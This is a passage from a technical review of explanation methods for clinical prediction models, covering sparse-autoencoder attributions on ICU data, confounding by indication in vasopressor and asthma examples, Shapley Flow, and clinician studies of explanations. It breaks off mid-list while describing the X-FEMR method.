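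In *TRAIL-UKB*, Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026) built a feature catalogue from the diagnosis histories of 502,383 UK Biobank participants and found recording artefacts among the clinical features. To check each feature, they compared the diagnoses surrounding it with those that normally accompany the diagnoses that activate it. For example, a feature for acid reflux that often occurs with gastritis is informative only if gastritis is more common alongside the feature than among people with reflux in general.

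### Faithfulness

Yeo and colleagues tested TI-SAE on 28,626 intensive-care episodes from MIMIC-III and 46,140 from MIMIC-IV. The models predicted death in hospital, readmission within 30 days, or a stay of more than seven days. The five types of model were a transformer, the same transformer with pretraining, and three published designs called HyMaTE, BAT and STraTS.

The faithfulness score averages comprehensiveness, the drop in the prediction after removing the top-ranked observations, over removals of up to half the observations. In the main test, the patient's nearest other value of the same variable replaces each removed value. These are the averages over both datasets and all three tasks:

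| Method | Transformer | Pretrained | HyMaTE | BAT | STraTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TI-SAE | 0.086 | 0.076 | 0.097 | 0.043 | 0.016 |
| Attention | 0.053 | 0.019 | 0.051 | – | 0.016 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.060 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.031 | 0.067 |
| TSR | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.062 | 0.037 | 0.071 |
| WinIT | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.032 | 0.021 | 0.032 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.029 |
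| Random scores | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

TSR is a gradient method that rescales its scores in two steps. TI-SAE ranks first for four of the five model types, by a wide margin for three of them.

The comparison is not quite even, because the selector's training goals closely resemble comprehensiveness and sufficiency, while Integrated Gradients has no training. WinIT and TimeSHAP were designed for regular series without gaps, so Yeo and colleagues had to adapt both, and they ran WinIT without its generator. The low scores may partly reflect these adaptations.

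The ranking also depends heavily on the replacement. This table shows which method scored highest for each type of model:

| Removed values | Transformer | Pretrained | HyMaTE | BAT | STraTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest value | TI-SAE | TI-SAE | TI-SAE | TI-SAE | TSR |
| Deleted | TI-SAE | TI-SAE | Attention | TSR | DynaMask |
| Median value | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients | TI-SAE | TSR | Integrated Gradients |

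The lead therefore falls from four of five model types to two with deletion and one with medians. Integrated Gradients, for which Yeo and colleagues used each variable's median as the baseline, ranked first three times when the test used the same medians. This fits the earlier reversal between WinIT and Integrated Gradients, where each did better in the test that resembled its own way of filling gaps. A hospital should not rely on a lead that appears with only one of the three replacements.

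The poor result for STraTS has a clearer cause. STraTS repeatedly averages the input and output of its layers, which makes the cells of the grid more alike, and TI-SAE relies on differences between them. For deaths in MIMIC-III, replacing that step with a more standard one raised TI-SAE's score from 0.015 to 0.044, close to the 0.048 for Integrated Gradients. Before applying the method to a new model, users should check that its hidden states still distinguish individual variables.

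Yeo and colleagues also removed parts of TI-SAE to find out which ones mattered. With the basic transformer and deaths in MIMIC-III, the full method scored 0.149:

- Without the limit on variables per pattern, the score fell to 0.061.
- Without the time windows, it was 0.145.
- Without the grouping by organ system, it rose to 0.184.
- With the selector applied directly to the hidden states and no dictionary, it was 0.038.
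- With an ordinary sparse autoencoder and a modified selector, it was 0.155.

The time windows and organ groups therefore make the explanation readable but not more faithful. Without the windows, pattern activity was spread almost evenly over the 48 hours. Without the organ groups, the share of patterns with at least two variables from one organ system fell from 91.9% to 36.9%.

A random dictionary with its own trained selector would be another useful control. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that dictionaries whose directions stayed close to their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on standard measures, and sometimes scored higher. If the same happened here, much of TI-SAE's score would come from the selector and the limit on variables rather than from its learned patterns.

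### Organ failure as a yardstick for plausibility

Yeo and colleagues used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score to measure plausibility without asking a clinician about every cell. According to *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*, SOFA rates breathing, clotting, the liver, the circulation, the nervous system and the kidneys from 0 to 4 each. For example, a creatinine above 1.2 mg/dL scores at least 1 for the kidneys, and one above 5.0 scores 4.

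The test checks whether a method gives higher scores to observations with any organ dysfunction than to those with none. The result is an AUC, where 0.5 is chance. Any organ dysfunction score above 0 counts as dysfunction, so the test treats a creatinine of 1.3 the same as one of 6.

TI-SAE had the highest average for the basic transformer (0.593), WinIT for the pretrained transformer (0.611) and STraTS (0.621), and TSR for HyMaTE (0.625) and BAT (0.608). Plausibility and faithfulness can differ widely. WinIT, for example, highlighted clinically abnormal readings about as well as any method, but removing its top-ranked observations had little effect on the predictions.

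The scores behind these averages vary widely. With the basic transformer, TI-SAE reached 0.756 for deaths in MIMIC-III but only 0.312 for long stays in MIMIC-IV, where it ranked readings with organ dysfunction well below the others.

Agreement with SOFA seems too strict a requirement for plausibility, though Yeo and colleagues call it a necessary condition. About 86% of the patients survived, and a model may predict a low risk because a patient's blood pressure and consciousness are normal. A faithful explanation would then highlight those normal readings and score lower on agreement with SOFA. Separate results for high-risk and low-risk predictions would show how often this happens.

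Yeo and colleagues used the 1996 version of SOFA, and researchers proposed a successor, SOFA-2, in 2025. *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* reports an AUC for predicting death of 0.79 for SOFA-2 and 0.77 for the original. The gain is small, but SOFA-2 changes the scoring for several organs, so some individual readings would count differently.

### Retraining and newer patients

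When Yeo and colleagues retrained only the selector and kept the dictionary fixed, the lists of a patient's top 64 patterns had an average overlap of 0.708, equivalent to about 53 shared patterns.

Retraining the dictionary changes more. Yeo and colleagues matched each pattern with its closest counterpart from another training run. In 82% of pairs, the two patterns shared at least two of their top three variables, compared with 0.8% of random pairs. But the correlation between their activity across patients was only 0.36. So two runs can both produce a pattern of creatinine and urea, with each version active in rather different patients.

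None of these tests retrains the clinical model, and retraining is what made the thousand LSTMs disagree. The closest evidence comes from comparing the basic and pretrained transformers. Their dictionaries had similar variables in 88% of matched pairs, but agreement about which patterns mattered most was only 0.163, where 1 is perfect and 0.055 is chance. The two models were also compared at different layers, so the comparison may overstate the effect of retraining. Still, the shared dictionary seems more stable than the explanation of any one patient.

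To test the dictionary on newer patients, Yeo and colleagues trained the model, dictionary and selector on MIMIC-III and applied them unchanged to MIMIC-IV admissions from 2014 onwards. The dictionary's faithfulness fell from 0.149 to 0.130, a smaller drop than that of Integrated Gradients, which fell from 0.086 to 0.045. Agreement with SOFA stayed at 0.756, but the number of patterns that were never selected rose from 26 to 440. Both datasets come from the same hospital, so the test covers changes over time but not differences between hospitals.

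### The clinicians' ratings

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote a short label for each pattern based on its variables, its association with death and some example patients. Four hospital clinicians, each with at least ten years of experience, rated 30 of these labels from 1 to 5. Their average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40.

Six of the labels received a rating of 2 or lower from at least one clinician. One problem was overly specific labels, such as "cardiogenic shock" for variables that could not distinguish one kind of shock from another. Agreement between pairs of raters was modest, with a weighted kappa of 0.11 to 0.47 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). All 30 labels came from the basic transformer and deaths in MIMIC-III, where TI-SAE also agreed best with SOFA. The ratings show that the labels mostly fit the example patients but do not test whether the model relies on those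 patterns.

The same clinicians compared written explanations for 50 patients. Claude wrote one from TI-SAE's top five patterns, with their labels, and the other from the 75 readings that Integrated Gradients ranked highest. It also had the patient's full table of values both times. These are the majority votes:

| Question | TI-SAE | Integrated Gradients | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which better identifies clinical concepts? | 39 | 4 | 7 |
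| Which is more useful for deciding what to do next? | 23 | 9 | 18 |
| Which better reflects its source analysis? | 4 | 4 | 42 |

Yeo and colleagues call the last question "faithfulness", but it concerns only whether the text accurately reports the patterns or scores Claude received. An explanation could do well on it even if those patterns had nothing to do with the model's prediction.

The clinicians preferred TI-SAE overall but often disagreed about individual patients. When two of them both had a preference on clinical concepts, they agreed 68% of the time. Because all four leaned towards TI-SAE, they would have agreed about 64% of the time even if their choices for each patient had been unrelated.

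Much of the preference probably comes from the labels. A second language model, GPT-4o, judged the same kind of comparison and preferred TI-SAE on concepts by 33 to 15. When Yeo and colleagues removed the labels and descriptions, the result was 24 to 23. When they instead had Claude summarise each patient's Integrated Gradients readings before writing the explanation, Integrated Gradients won by 39 to 11. Clinicians did not repeat these comparisons, so we don't know how much they would value the patterns without the labels. A hospital that mainly wants readable text could summarise ordinary attribution scores, but the summaries would not use the same patterns for every patient.

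### Patterns without edges

In one example from the task of predicting death, TI-SAE selected a pattern of poor kidney function around hour 20, one of acute kidney injury around hour 33 and one of coma around hour 46. The selector scores each window separately and does not measure how much the pattern at hour 46 depends on the one at hour 20. TI-SAE therefore does not establish the pathway from failing kidneys to coma that a reader will naturally see in this sequence.

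Even the apparent progression in the kidneys is uncertain. The pattern at hour 20 is labeled "chronic kidney disease", which can't have begun that day. Both kidney patterns include blood urea nitrogen and creatinine, so they may partly describe the same continuing problem. The hidden states can also contain information from other readings, so the window in which the model represents a pattern may not be exactly when the patient's condition changed.

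A single pattern also cannot directly represent the order of events, because all its variables share the same activity curve and windows. In the simulated life histories, one pattern could include both Dynamic and Loss events, but it could not place the Dynamic event in an early window and the Loss event in a later one. Representing that order would require two separate patterns, with nothing to connect them.

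A researcher could test for links between patterns by removing the kidney pattern, the coma pattern and then both, which would show whether their effects on the prediction depend on each other. With 64 windows there are 2,016 pairs to test, far fewer than the 40,432 edges in a kidney patient's graph. But TI-SAE extracts both patterns after the model has computed its hidden states, so removing one cannot change the other. To find out whether the earlier pattern influences the later one, the researcher would have to change the kidney readings around hour 20, rerun the whole model and check whether the coma pattern's activity at hour 46 changes.

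## Why a traced pathway may not be a disease pathway

Even if changing the early kidney readings changed the later coma pattern, that would only show how the model links the two, not that kidney failure caused the patient's coma. A trace that describes the model with complete accuracy can therefore still mislead a doctor about the patient.

Suppose an intensive care patient's blood pressure falls at hour 10, staff start a vasopressor at hour 11, and the patient later dies. A model predicted a high risk of death, and a trace shows a strong path from the blood pressure through the vasopressor to that prediction. This path doesn't show that the drug did harm, though a doctor might read it that way. Deleting the vasopressor from the record and rerunning the model would test whether the model uses that entry, but it wouldn't show what would have happened to the patient without the drug.

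Li and Padman use a similar sequence to motivate Chain-of-Influence, though they call their chains associations. Their intensive-care table has no treatments, so a vasopressor can never appear in the traces, even though it would affect later readings. An edge from low blood pressure at hour 10 to a fast heart rate at hour 12 might therefore reflect the drug's effect, and the graph would not show this.

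### Sicker patients get more treatment

Doctors start vasopressors when blood pressure is low and not recovering. These patients are more likely to die than others, with or without the drug. Because of this confounding by indication, treated patients can die more often than untreated patients even if the drug saves lives.

Imagine a hospital with 1,000 patients whose blood pressure has fallen. The drug cuts everyone's risk of death by a fifth, but staff give it mainly to patients in severe shock:

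| | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe shock | 160 of 400 (40%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Mild shock | 8 of 100 (8%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| All patients | 168 of 500 (33.6%) | 90 of 500 (18%) |

A model given information about the drug but not the severity should predict a 33.6% risk of death for treated patients and 18% for the rest. Those predictions are correct for this hospital, and a faithful trace would show the drug adding 15.6 percentage points to the predicted risk. But the drug lowers mortality by an average of 6 percentage points, since 24% of the 1,000 patients would die if staff treated everyone, compared with 30% if they treated no one.

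Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, proves that this gap is what one should expect from an ideal predictor trained on observational data. The difference between its predictions with and without a treatment equals the treatment's effect plus a confounding term:

$$\underbrace{15.6}_{\text{difference in predictions}}=\underbrace{-6}_{\text{effect of the drug}}+\underbrace{21.6}_{\text{confounding}}$$

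The confounding term disappears if the model has and uses enough information about why patients received the treatment. More patients alone would not remove it, and even with a million patients like these, the model would still add 15.6 points for the drug.

### Asking forecasting models "what if?"

Some forecasting models let users add a treatment to a patient's record and see how the forecast changes, which makes confounding easier to detect.

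In *FlatASCEND*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) tested a model that generates possible continuations of a patient's record. For each of ten comparisons, they took 500 patients from MIMIC-IV, made two copies of each record with different treatments, and simulated what happened next. Vasopressors raised simulated mortality by 6.9 percentage points. Insulin appeared to raise blood sugar, presumably because doctors give it to patients whose blood sugar is already high.

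The model got some drug effects right, such as steroids raising blood sugar and warfarin slowing clotting. But nine of the ten comparisons were statistically significant, including the wrong result for insulin, so significance did not separate real effects from confounding. Shuffling the patients' histories was more informative, because it halved the effect of steroids on blood sugar but left the false effect of insulin almost unchanged. This suggests that the insulin result came from a general pattern in the training data rather than from the patient's condition, though Sainsbury and colleagues tried the shuffle on only three comparisons.

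A model can forecast well and still have this problem. In *TWICE*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model on the intensive-care records of 127,332 patients. Its AUC averaged 0.836 across 19 outcomes, against 0.834 for the best of 144 models trained specifically for those tasks. When the researchers added drugs to patients' records, the model reproduced known side effects, and its forecasts barely changed for an inert drug. But for the measurements that treatments are meant to correct, the opposite treatment moved the forecast in the same direction as the right one. The model seems to use a treatment order as a sign of illness. The opposite-treatment test is more demanding than the inert-drug test, which would miss this error if staff don't order the inert drug in response to a crisis.

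*Auditing Black-Box Trends*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, proposes a Causal Hallucination Score for this kind of error. The score measures how far a forecasting model's what-if answers diverge from those of a reference model with more causal structure. The audit applied it to two general-purpose forecasting models, Lag-Llama and Chronos-T5, using observational clinical data without further training. Both models predicted well, but their what-if answers linked vasopressors to higher mortality.

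The reference was GRU-D, a recurrent network designed for records with missing values. Its training took account of each patient's propensity, or estimated chance of receiving the treatment. The model's estimated average treatment effect was +0.005, which the audit interprets as a benefit. Doubly robust estimation and a placebo test supported this result. The first combines a model of who gets treated with a model of outcomes, only one of which has to be right. The second checks that a fake treatment has no effect.

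The score is only as reliable as the reference, which is itself a model's estimate. If +0.005 is a difference in probability, it is half a percentage point, and a small remaining bias could reverse its sign. The checks may also miss an unrecorded cause. In the imaginary hospital, if nobody recorded severity, neither the propensity model nor the outcome model would include it. A randomly assigned placebo would still correctly show no effect, so that check would not reveal the omission.

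Recording severity may not be enough either, because the model has to use it properly. Bai tested this with simulated series in which a third variable affected both the treatment and the outcome. Giving the models that variable's future values should have removed the confounding, but Chronos-2 still showed 58% of the confounding it had with only past values, and TiRex-2 showed 107%. Bai could nevertheless recover the true effect quite accurately from both models' internal states. Further training on 3,000 simulated series that included interventions reduced the confounding by up to 83%. The experiments show that a model can represent the right information without using it in its forecast, although they did not use clinical data.

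### How asthma came to look protective

Good care can also make a dangerous condition look safe. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home.

One system learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked well. On one dataset, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still rejected the network, because nobody could tell what other patterns of this kind it had learned.

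Caruana and colleagues later analysed 14,199 of the pneumonia patients with a model that has a separate risk curve for each feature and a few for pairs of features. Asthma again appeared protective, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. In a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the speaker said the team believed the 1990s network had learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease, which nobody noticed because the rule-based system hadn't learned them.

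The prediction for asthma was right for patients who received the usual care, but using it to send them home would have been dangerous, because they would have lost the care that kept their risk low. Something similar could happen with drops in blood pressure. Suppose one unit monitors patients continuously and treats every drop within minutes, while another checks less often and mostly records drops that have lasted for hours. A recorded drop in the first unit may then go with a fairly low risk of death. If managers concluded from this that such drops are harmless and relaxed the monitoring, the risk would rise.

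In Caruana and colleagues' model, an expert can set the asthma curve to zero or redraw it. A neural network is harder to correct. If developers deleted the asthma column and retrained the network, it might learn part of the same pattern from the columns for wheezing and chronic lung disease.

### Values nobody measured

Suppose the trace now runs from low blood pressure at hour 10 to high creatinine at hour 12 and then to death. This makes medical sense, because poor blood flow can injure the kidneys. But in the MIMIC-IV data for Chain-of-Influence, 93.1% of the hourly creatinine values are missing, which leaves an average of about three real results per patient in 48 hours. Blood pressure is missing in 51.6% of hours. If the gaps in the two measurements were independent, only about 3% of the edges from blood pressure to creatinine would connect two real measurements.

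Li and Padman fill the gaps with a method based on chained equations, which estimates each variable's missing values from the others. Suppose that, in the fitted equations, creatinine tends to be 0.1 mg/dL higher for every 5-point drop in blood pressure. If a patient's pressure has dropped by 20 points, the estimated creatinine will be 0.4 mg/dL higher. The model may then predict a higher risk, and the trace will pass through a kidney injury that no blood test has found. The trace is still faithful, because the model did use the estimate.

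The imputation can also obscure the order of events. Depending on how the analyst arranges the table, the equations might use a blood test from hour 20 to estimate creatinine at hour 12. Hourly rows also hide the order within each hour, because a fall in pressure at 10:05 and a recovery at 10:50 end up in the same row. TWICE records event times to the minute, but when several events share a minute, its software always puts measurements before treatments. In some records, a low pressure will therefore appear before a drug only because of that rule.

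A real creatinine result has a different problem, because somebody decided to order the test. When blood pressure falls, a doctor may order several blood tests at once. The model's input includes columns that show which values staff measured, so the model can raise the predicted risk because a test was done, whatever the result. In the pneumonia data, patients without a blood urea nitrogen result had a lower predicted risk, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look well. A graph of only the 15 clinical features would leave out this route.

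Developers could check for these problems in several ways:

- Mark every value in the trace as measured or estimated.
- Fill the gaps several times with different plausible values, and see whether the path survives.
- Change the creatinine value but leave the "measured" column alone, then do the reverse, to see which one the prediction depends on.

### Bills and repeated diagnoses

The kidney data records care partly through its cost. If a patient spends a week in hospital during t5, a large bill appears in that row, and the illness that caused the stay may lower haemoglobin at t6. An edge from cost to haemoglobin would then connect two effects of the same illness.

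Patients who progressed to end-stage disease averaged $33,909 in inpatient costs, compared with $29,440 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45). The edges from inpatient cost in TFCAM's cohort graph are therefore weak evidence that these costs predict progression, and even weaker evidence that they cause it.

Diabetes is a more plausible cause of kidney decline. In the same data, 73% of patients who progressed had it, versus 59% of the others. But an edge from diabetes at t2 to diabetes at t3 only connects two records of a lasting condition. If a clerk deleted the diagnosis at t2, the patient would still have diabetes at t3. A causal graph should have arrows from the patient's underlying diabetes to the entry at each visit.

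### Stating a causal graph

To interpret a trace causally, an analyst first has to state which variables affect which, including any missing from the table. In the vasopressor example, severity affects blood pressure, the decision to treat and the risk of death. Blood pressure also affects the decision to treat, and the drug affects the risk of death.

Under this graph, the analyst should compare treated and untreated patients with similar severity. In the imaginary hospital, that means comparing 40% with 50% in severe shock and 8% with 10% in mild shock. The severe and mild groups are the same size, so the average difference is −6 points, which is the correct effect.

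The comparison assumes that the graph includes every important common cause of treatment and death, that the records measure those causes well, and that each severity group includes both treated and untreated patients. If nobody recorded severity, adding it to the graph would show that it confounds the comparison, but the analysis still could not adjust for it.

Treatment over time is harder to analyse because blood pressure at hour 12 depends on the drug given at hour 11 and also influences the dose at hour 13. Comparing only patients with the same pressure at hour 12 removes part of the first dose's benefit from the estimate, but ignoring that pressure leaves the effect of the later dose confounded.

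One solution is g-computation, which simulates the patient's course step by step under a chosen treatment plan. According to Lyu and colleagues, adding a treatment to a record and sampling possible futures is a form of g-computation. They note that the method assumes the record captures why staff gave each treatment. Their opposite-treatment result suggests that either the record did not capture those reasons or the model did not use them properly.

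### Shapley Flow: credit along the arrows

Shapley Flow divides a prediction among the arrows of a given causal graph. Wang and colleagues treat each arrow as a channel that carries a value from one variable to another. Until a channel opens, the receiving variable uses the comparison patient's value. The method opens the channels one path at a time, credits each change in the prediction to every arrow on that path, and averages over the possible orders.

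The credit entering any variable between the start of the graph and the prediction equals the credit leaving it. The credits across any complete cut through the graph also add up to the difference between the two patients' predictions, whereas the edges in Chain-of-Influence have no such total.

Suppose the comparison patient has normal blood pressure, no vasopressor and a predicted risk of 5%. The model adds 13 points for low blood pressure and 15.6 for the drug, for a total of 33.6%. If the low pressure fully explains why staff gave the drug, three methods divide the 28.6-point increase as follows:

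| Method | Credit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary SHAP | Blood pressure 13.0, vasopressor 15.6 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values, which credit the earliest causes | Blood pressure 28.6, vasopressor 0 |
| Shapley Flow | Blood pressure 13.0 directly and 15.6 through the vasopressor |

Shapley Flow gives the fullest account of the pathway, but the drug still appears to add 15.6 points of risk in an imaginary hospital where it saves lives. The graph's last arrows lead to the model's prediction, not to the patient's death, so even a correct graph of the inputs does not remove confounding the model has already learned.

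The method also assumes a complete causal graph and a good estimate of how each variable responds to its causes. Wang and colleagues demonstrated it on a nutrition survey of 9,932 people. They based their graph on what they called their limited understanding of the causes, and they say it is oversimplified and only for illustration.

But leaving out the graph can also mislead. When one 40-year-old was compared with a 35-year-old, ordinary SHAP gave age a score of 0.10 and asymmetric Shapley values gave it 0.16. A version of SHAP that accounts for correlations among the inputs gave it −0.26, as if being older protected this person. Wang and colleagues argue that methods without an explicit graph still rely on causal assumptions, but that these are less visible.

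In a test on a chain of four identical variables, where the model used only the last, ordinary SHAP credited the last variable, asymmetric Shapley values credited the first, and Shapley Flow credited the whole chain. Repeated diabetes entries look much like this chain. If an analyst draws an arrow from each visit's diabetes entry to the next, Shapley Flow will produce a path through the visits. If the analyst instead draws separate arrows from the underlying disease to each entry, that path disappears, although the model and its prediction haven't changed.

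For the intensive-care version of Chain-of-Influence, an analyst would need to justify a graph of 720 cells, perhaps by repeating the same arrows every hour. The analyst would also have to add the vasopressor to the data, because without it the graph would omit a central part of the sequence.

### Data from interventions

A randomised trial avoids confounding by indication because chance decides who gets the treatment, so severity is similar in both groups on average. It relies on most patients receiving their assigned treatment and staying in the study, and on their being similar to the patients a doctor wants to treat. The result is an average effect, which may differ from the effect on any one patient. A trial of a vasopressor would also test only the drug's effect on death, not the rest of the pathway, such as whether the drug worked by raising blood pressure.

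Doctors can't ethically withhold a vasopressor from someone in severe shock just to test a model, but they can compare two vasopressors. FlatASCEND's simulations agreed with VASST, a trial that found no clear difference in mortality between vasopressin and norepinephrine. Because doctors give both drugs for similar reasons, confounding by indication should affect this comparison less than one between treated and untreated patients. But the agreement is weak evidence that the model has learned the drugs' effects, since a model that couldn't distinguish between them would also predict no difference.

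Researchers can also try to estimate an intervention's effect from ordinary records, but the necessary comparisons may be rare. *Doubly Robust Learning of Heterogeneous Survival Treatment Effects under Time-Varying Treatments* (2026) estimates survival if patients continue or stop vasopressors. Of the 1,655 patients in its test group, 1,285 had a known outcome and continued the drugs throughout the treatment period or until they died. Of these 1,285 patients, 140 died within 48 hours. In the whole cohort, only 23 patients stopped and died within 48 hours, too few for the researchers to check their predictions for stopping as they did for continuing. A count of 23 deaths has an uncertainty of roughly ±40% from chance alone. Staff are also more likely to stop the drugs when a patient is recovering, which can make stopping look safer than it is.

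Even with more patients, nobody can observe the same person both with and without the drug. *CAETC* (2026), a method for estimating treatment effects over time, therefore tests its what-if answers on simulated patients. On real MIMIC-III records, it can check only the outcomes that occurred. The paper argues that this check is still useful because smaller errors on those outcomes imply a tighter limit on the overall error. But the model in the imaginary hospital would pass the check perfectly, because its predictions of 33.6% and 18% match the death rates in the records.

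## How clinicians judge a traced pathway

A model can match the death rates in its records and still produce a misleading pathway, so someone with medical knowledge has to judge whether the pathway makes sense. Researchers have asked clinicians about explanations of predictions made from records over time, but mostly about which ones they prefer and trust. There is much less evidence on whether the explanations improve clinicians' decisions.

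### Three kinds of explanation for a ward patient

Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, explained an LSTM that predicts whether a ward patient will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. They recruited nurses and physicians from two American university health systems. Of the 62 who started the survey, 39 finished it, and they may have been more interested in explanations than the rest.

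Each participant reviewed five synthetic patients. The researchers made these from real high-risk records by changing a random tenth of the time points in a tenth of the features, always towards higher risk. Every patient came with three explanations. For one patient, they included the following:

- The attribution, from Integrated Gradients, gave the highest score to the concentration of oxygen the patient was receiving at 25.8 hours.
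- The counterfactual changed the record until the patient's predicted risk dropped out of the top 5%. It needed a lower heart rate, a lower breathing rate, less delivered oxygen and a higher systolic blood pressure.
- The rule listed conditions that were enough to keep the prediction in the top 5%. Lactate had to be above 1.4 at 20.4 hours. At 25.8 hours, the breathing rate had to be above 20, the heart rate above 92 and the oxygen concentration above the 21% in ordinary air.

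Participants first looked at a table of the patient's measurements and ranked the five features that best showed the patient was at high risk. After each explanation they could change their ranking, and they rated their agreement with several statements from −2 to +2. These are the averages:

| Measure | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation increased my trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
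| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Number of features whose rank changed | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attributions had a statistically significant lead on all four measures, but the lead was less than a quarter of a point on the rating scale. When participants rated each type of explanation in general at the end, the lead was significant only for how much they felt that type had influenced them.

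Part of the attributions' lead may come from how much they displayed. They showed the five top-scoring features plus any others that appeared in the counterfactual or the rule, for an average of 5.6 features. The counterfactuals averaged 3.8 features and the rules 3.8 conditions, so the attributions gave participants more information to use when changing their rankings.

The study also could not show whether the extra trust was deserved, because the model rated all five patients as high-risk and an expert clinician agreed. Participants never had to recognise a false alarm, as nurses on a real ward do. Changing a feature's rank is not a treatment decision either, and Brown and colleagues caution that in earlier studies, explanations led to worse decisions when the prediction was wrong.

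Someone who read the counterfactual as advice might turn down the oxygen of a patient who is struggling to breathe. The model links oxygen with risk because staff give more of it to sicker patients, so lowering the number in the record lowers the predicted risk without helping the patient.

None of the three explanations linked one reading to another, so the study did not test pathways directly. But 30 of the 39 participants wanted attributions to show only the few most important features, and 32 of 38 wanted shorter rules. A kidney patient's top-3 graph, with up to 27 edges between visits, is probably more than many of them would want to read. Physicians and nurses may also need different displays. Physicians considered explanations more important after seeing some, while nurses' views did not change. Brown and colleagues suggest that nurses' work follows set protocols more closely, so an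 explanation is less likely to change what they do.

### Interviews about sepsis

In *A machine learning framework for interpretable predictions in patient pathways*, Zilker, Weinzierl and colleagues (2024) introduced PatWay-Net, which predicts whether a patient with symptoms of sepsis will go to intensive care. They trained it on data from 724 patients at a Dutch hospital. The network processes each feature separately, except for one pair that it may combine, so a dashboard can plot how much each feature adds to the prediction at each step. This restriction lowered the AUC slightly, to 0.734, compared with 0.757 for a similar model with an ordinary LSTM.

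The researchers interviewed four clinicians from different hospitals, who worked in surgery, trauma surgery, internal medicine and anaesthesiology. All four said they would not trust such predictions without an explanation. They found the plots useful and said the dashboard would increase their trust. They asked for simple plots because they often have to act quickly. Those who compared the dashboard's plots with SHAP plots found the dashboard's clearer.

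These are favourable opinions from four people. The interviews did not compare the clinicians' decisions with and without the dashboard, so they are evidence that doctors might accept the system, but not that patients would benefit.

Two of the dashboard's plots show why a reviewer needs to check more than whether a display looks sensible. In one patient's plot, the white-cell count raises the predicted risk during the first three time steps, before anyone has measured it, and the effect falls when the first result arrives. The network probably receives a 0 when there is no result, but 0 also stands for the lowest count in the data, because the researchers rescaled every measurement to run from 0 to 1. A doctor could therefore see a warning about white cells before the laboratory has tested any.

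The other plot shows predicted risk falling with age, although older people generally do worse with sepsis. Zilker and colleagues suggest that the hospital's patients were unusually old, or that it had special protocols for older patients. The second explanation is reasonable because the outcome is admission to intensive care, which staff decide. The plot comes directly from the model's own calculation, so it describes the model accurately, but a reviewer who accepted only plausible effects would have rejected it.

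### An earlier review by doctors

In *TRACER*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2020) present a model that predicts acute kidney injury two days ahead from seven days of hospital records, and death in hospital from 48 hours of MIMIC-III data. It charts each feature's importance over time, either for one patient or for all patients. As part of their case for the model, the team reported that their clinical collaborators agreed the patterns were medically meaningful.

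For the single-patient charts, the researchers plotted features that doctors had identified as informative for diagnosis. The charts were therefore likely to look medically sensible whatever the model had learned. A stricter review would have asked doctors to judge the features that the model weighted most heavily.

The medical explanations were also very flexible. C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, became more important as the kidney injury approached, which the paper attributes to worsening inflammation. Blood in the urine had a steady importance, which it attributes to a lasting link with kidney disease. In the model of hospital deaths, the importance of potassium and sodium was low and flat for some patients and widely scattered for others. The paper attributes the flat pattern to mild disturbances being common in intensive care, and the scattered one to some disturbances being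 severe. These explanations may all be true, but it is hard to think of a pattern that doctors could not have explained in a similar way.

### When the AI is wrong

An August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* measured decisions, although it used photographs of skin lesions rather than records over time. According to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), primary care doctors and members of the public tried to diagnose the lesions. They saw an AI prediction on its own, the prediction with an explanation written by a language model, or example images of similar conditions.

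When the AI was right, the written explanations improved the public's accuracy by 13.4%, more than either of the other kinds of help. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1% with the explanations and by 14.6% with the prediction alone. The explanations also often made people more confident in the wrong answer.

Doctors were harder to mislead, but adding explanations to the prediction did not make them more accurate. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with the explanations and by 25.8% with the prediction alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanations did make the doctors' confidence a better guide to whether they were right.

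These results may not apply to a graph of blood tests, but they are a good reason not to treat reported trust as a benefit. False alarms are also common in hospital monitoring. In Kapur and colleagues' study of children's ambulance journeys, only about 13% of respiratory alarms were correct, so if every alarm came with an explanation, most of the explanations would be for false alarms.

A useful trial of traced pathways would include false alarms at a realistic rate and randomly assign clinicians to see the alert with or without the pathway. It would record what they did next, such as checking a sensor, ordering a test or calling a senior doctor, and how long it took. If the pathway helped clinicians find more deteriorating patients but also led them to treat more healthy ones, asking whether they trusted it would not reveal the second effect.

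### Counting matches with a list

Clinicians don't have time to review thousands of explanations, so Huang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *X-FEMR*, propose an automated substitute. They study a large model, pretrained on the records of 2.57 million patients, as it predicts long hospital stays and transfers to intensive care. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a smaller transformer to imitate the large model's predictions.
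2. Use SHAP to find the events in patients' records that most influence the smaller model.
3. Count how many of those events appear on a list of predictors that earlier medical research supports.

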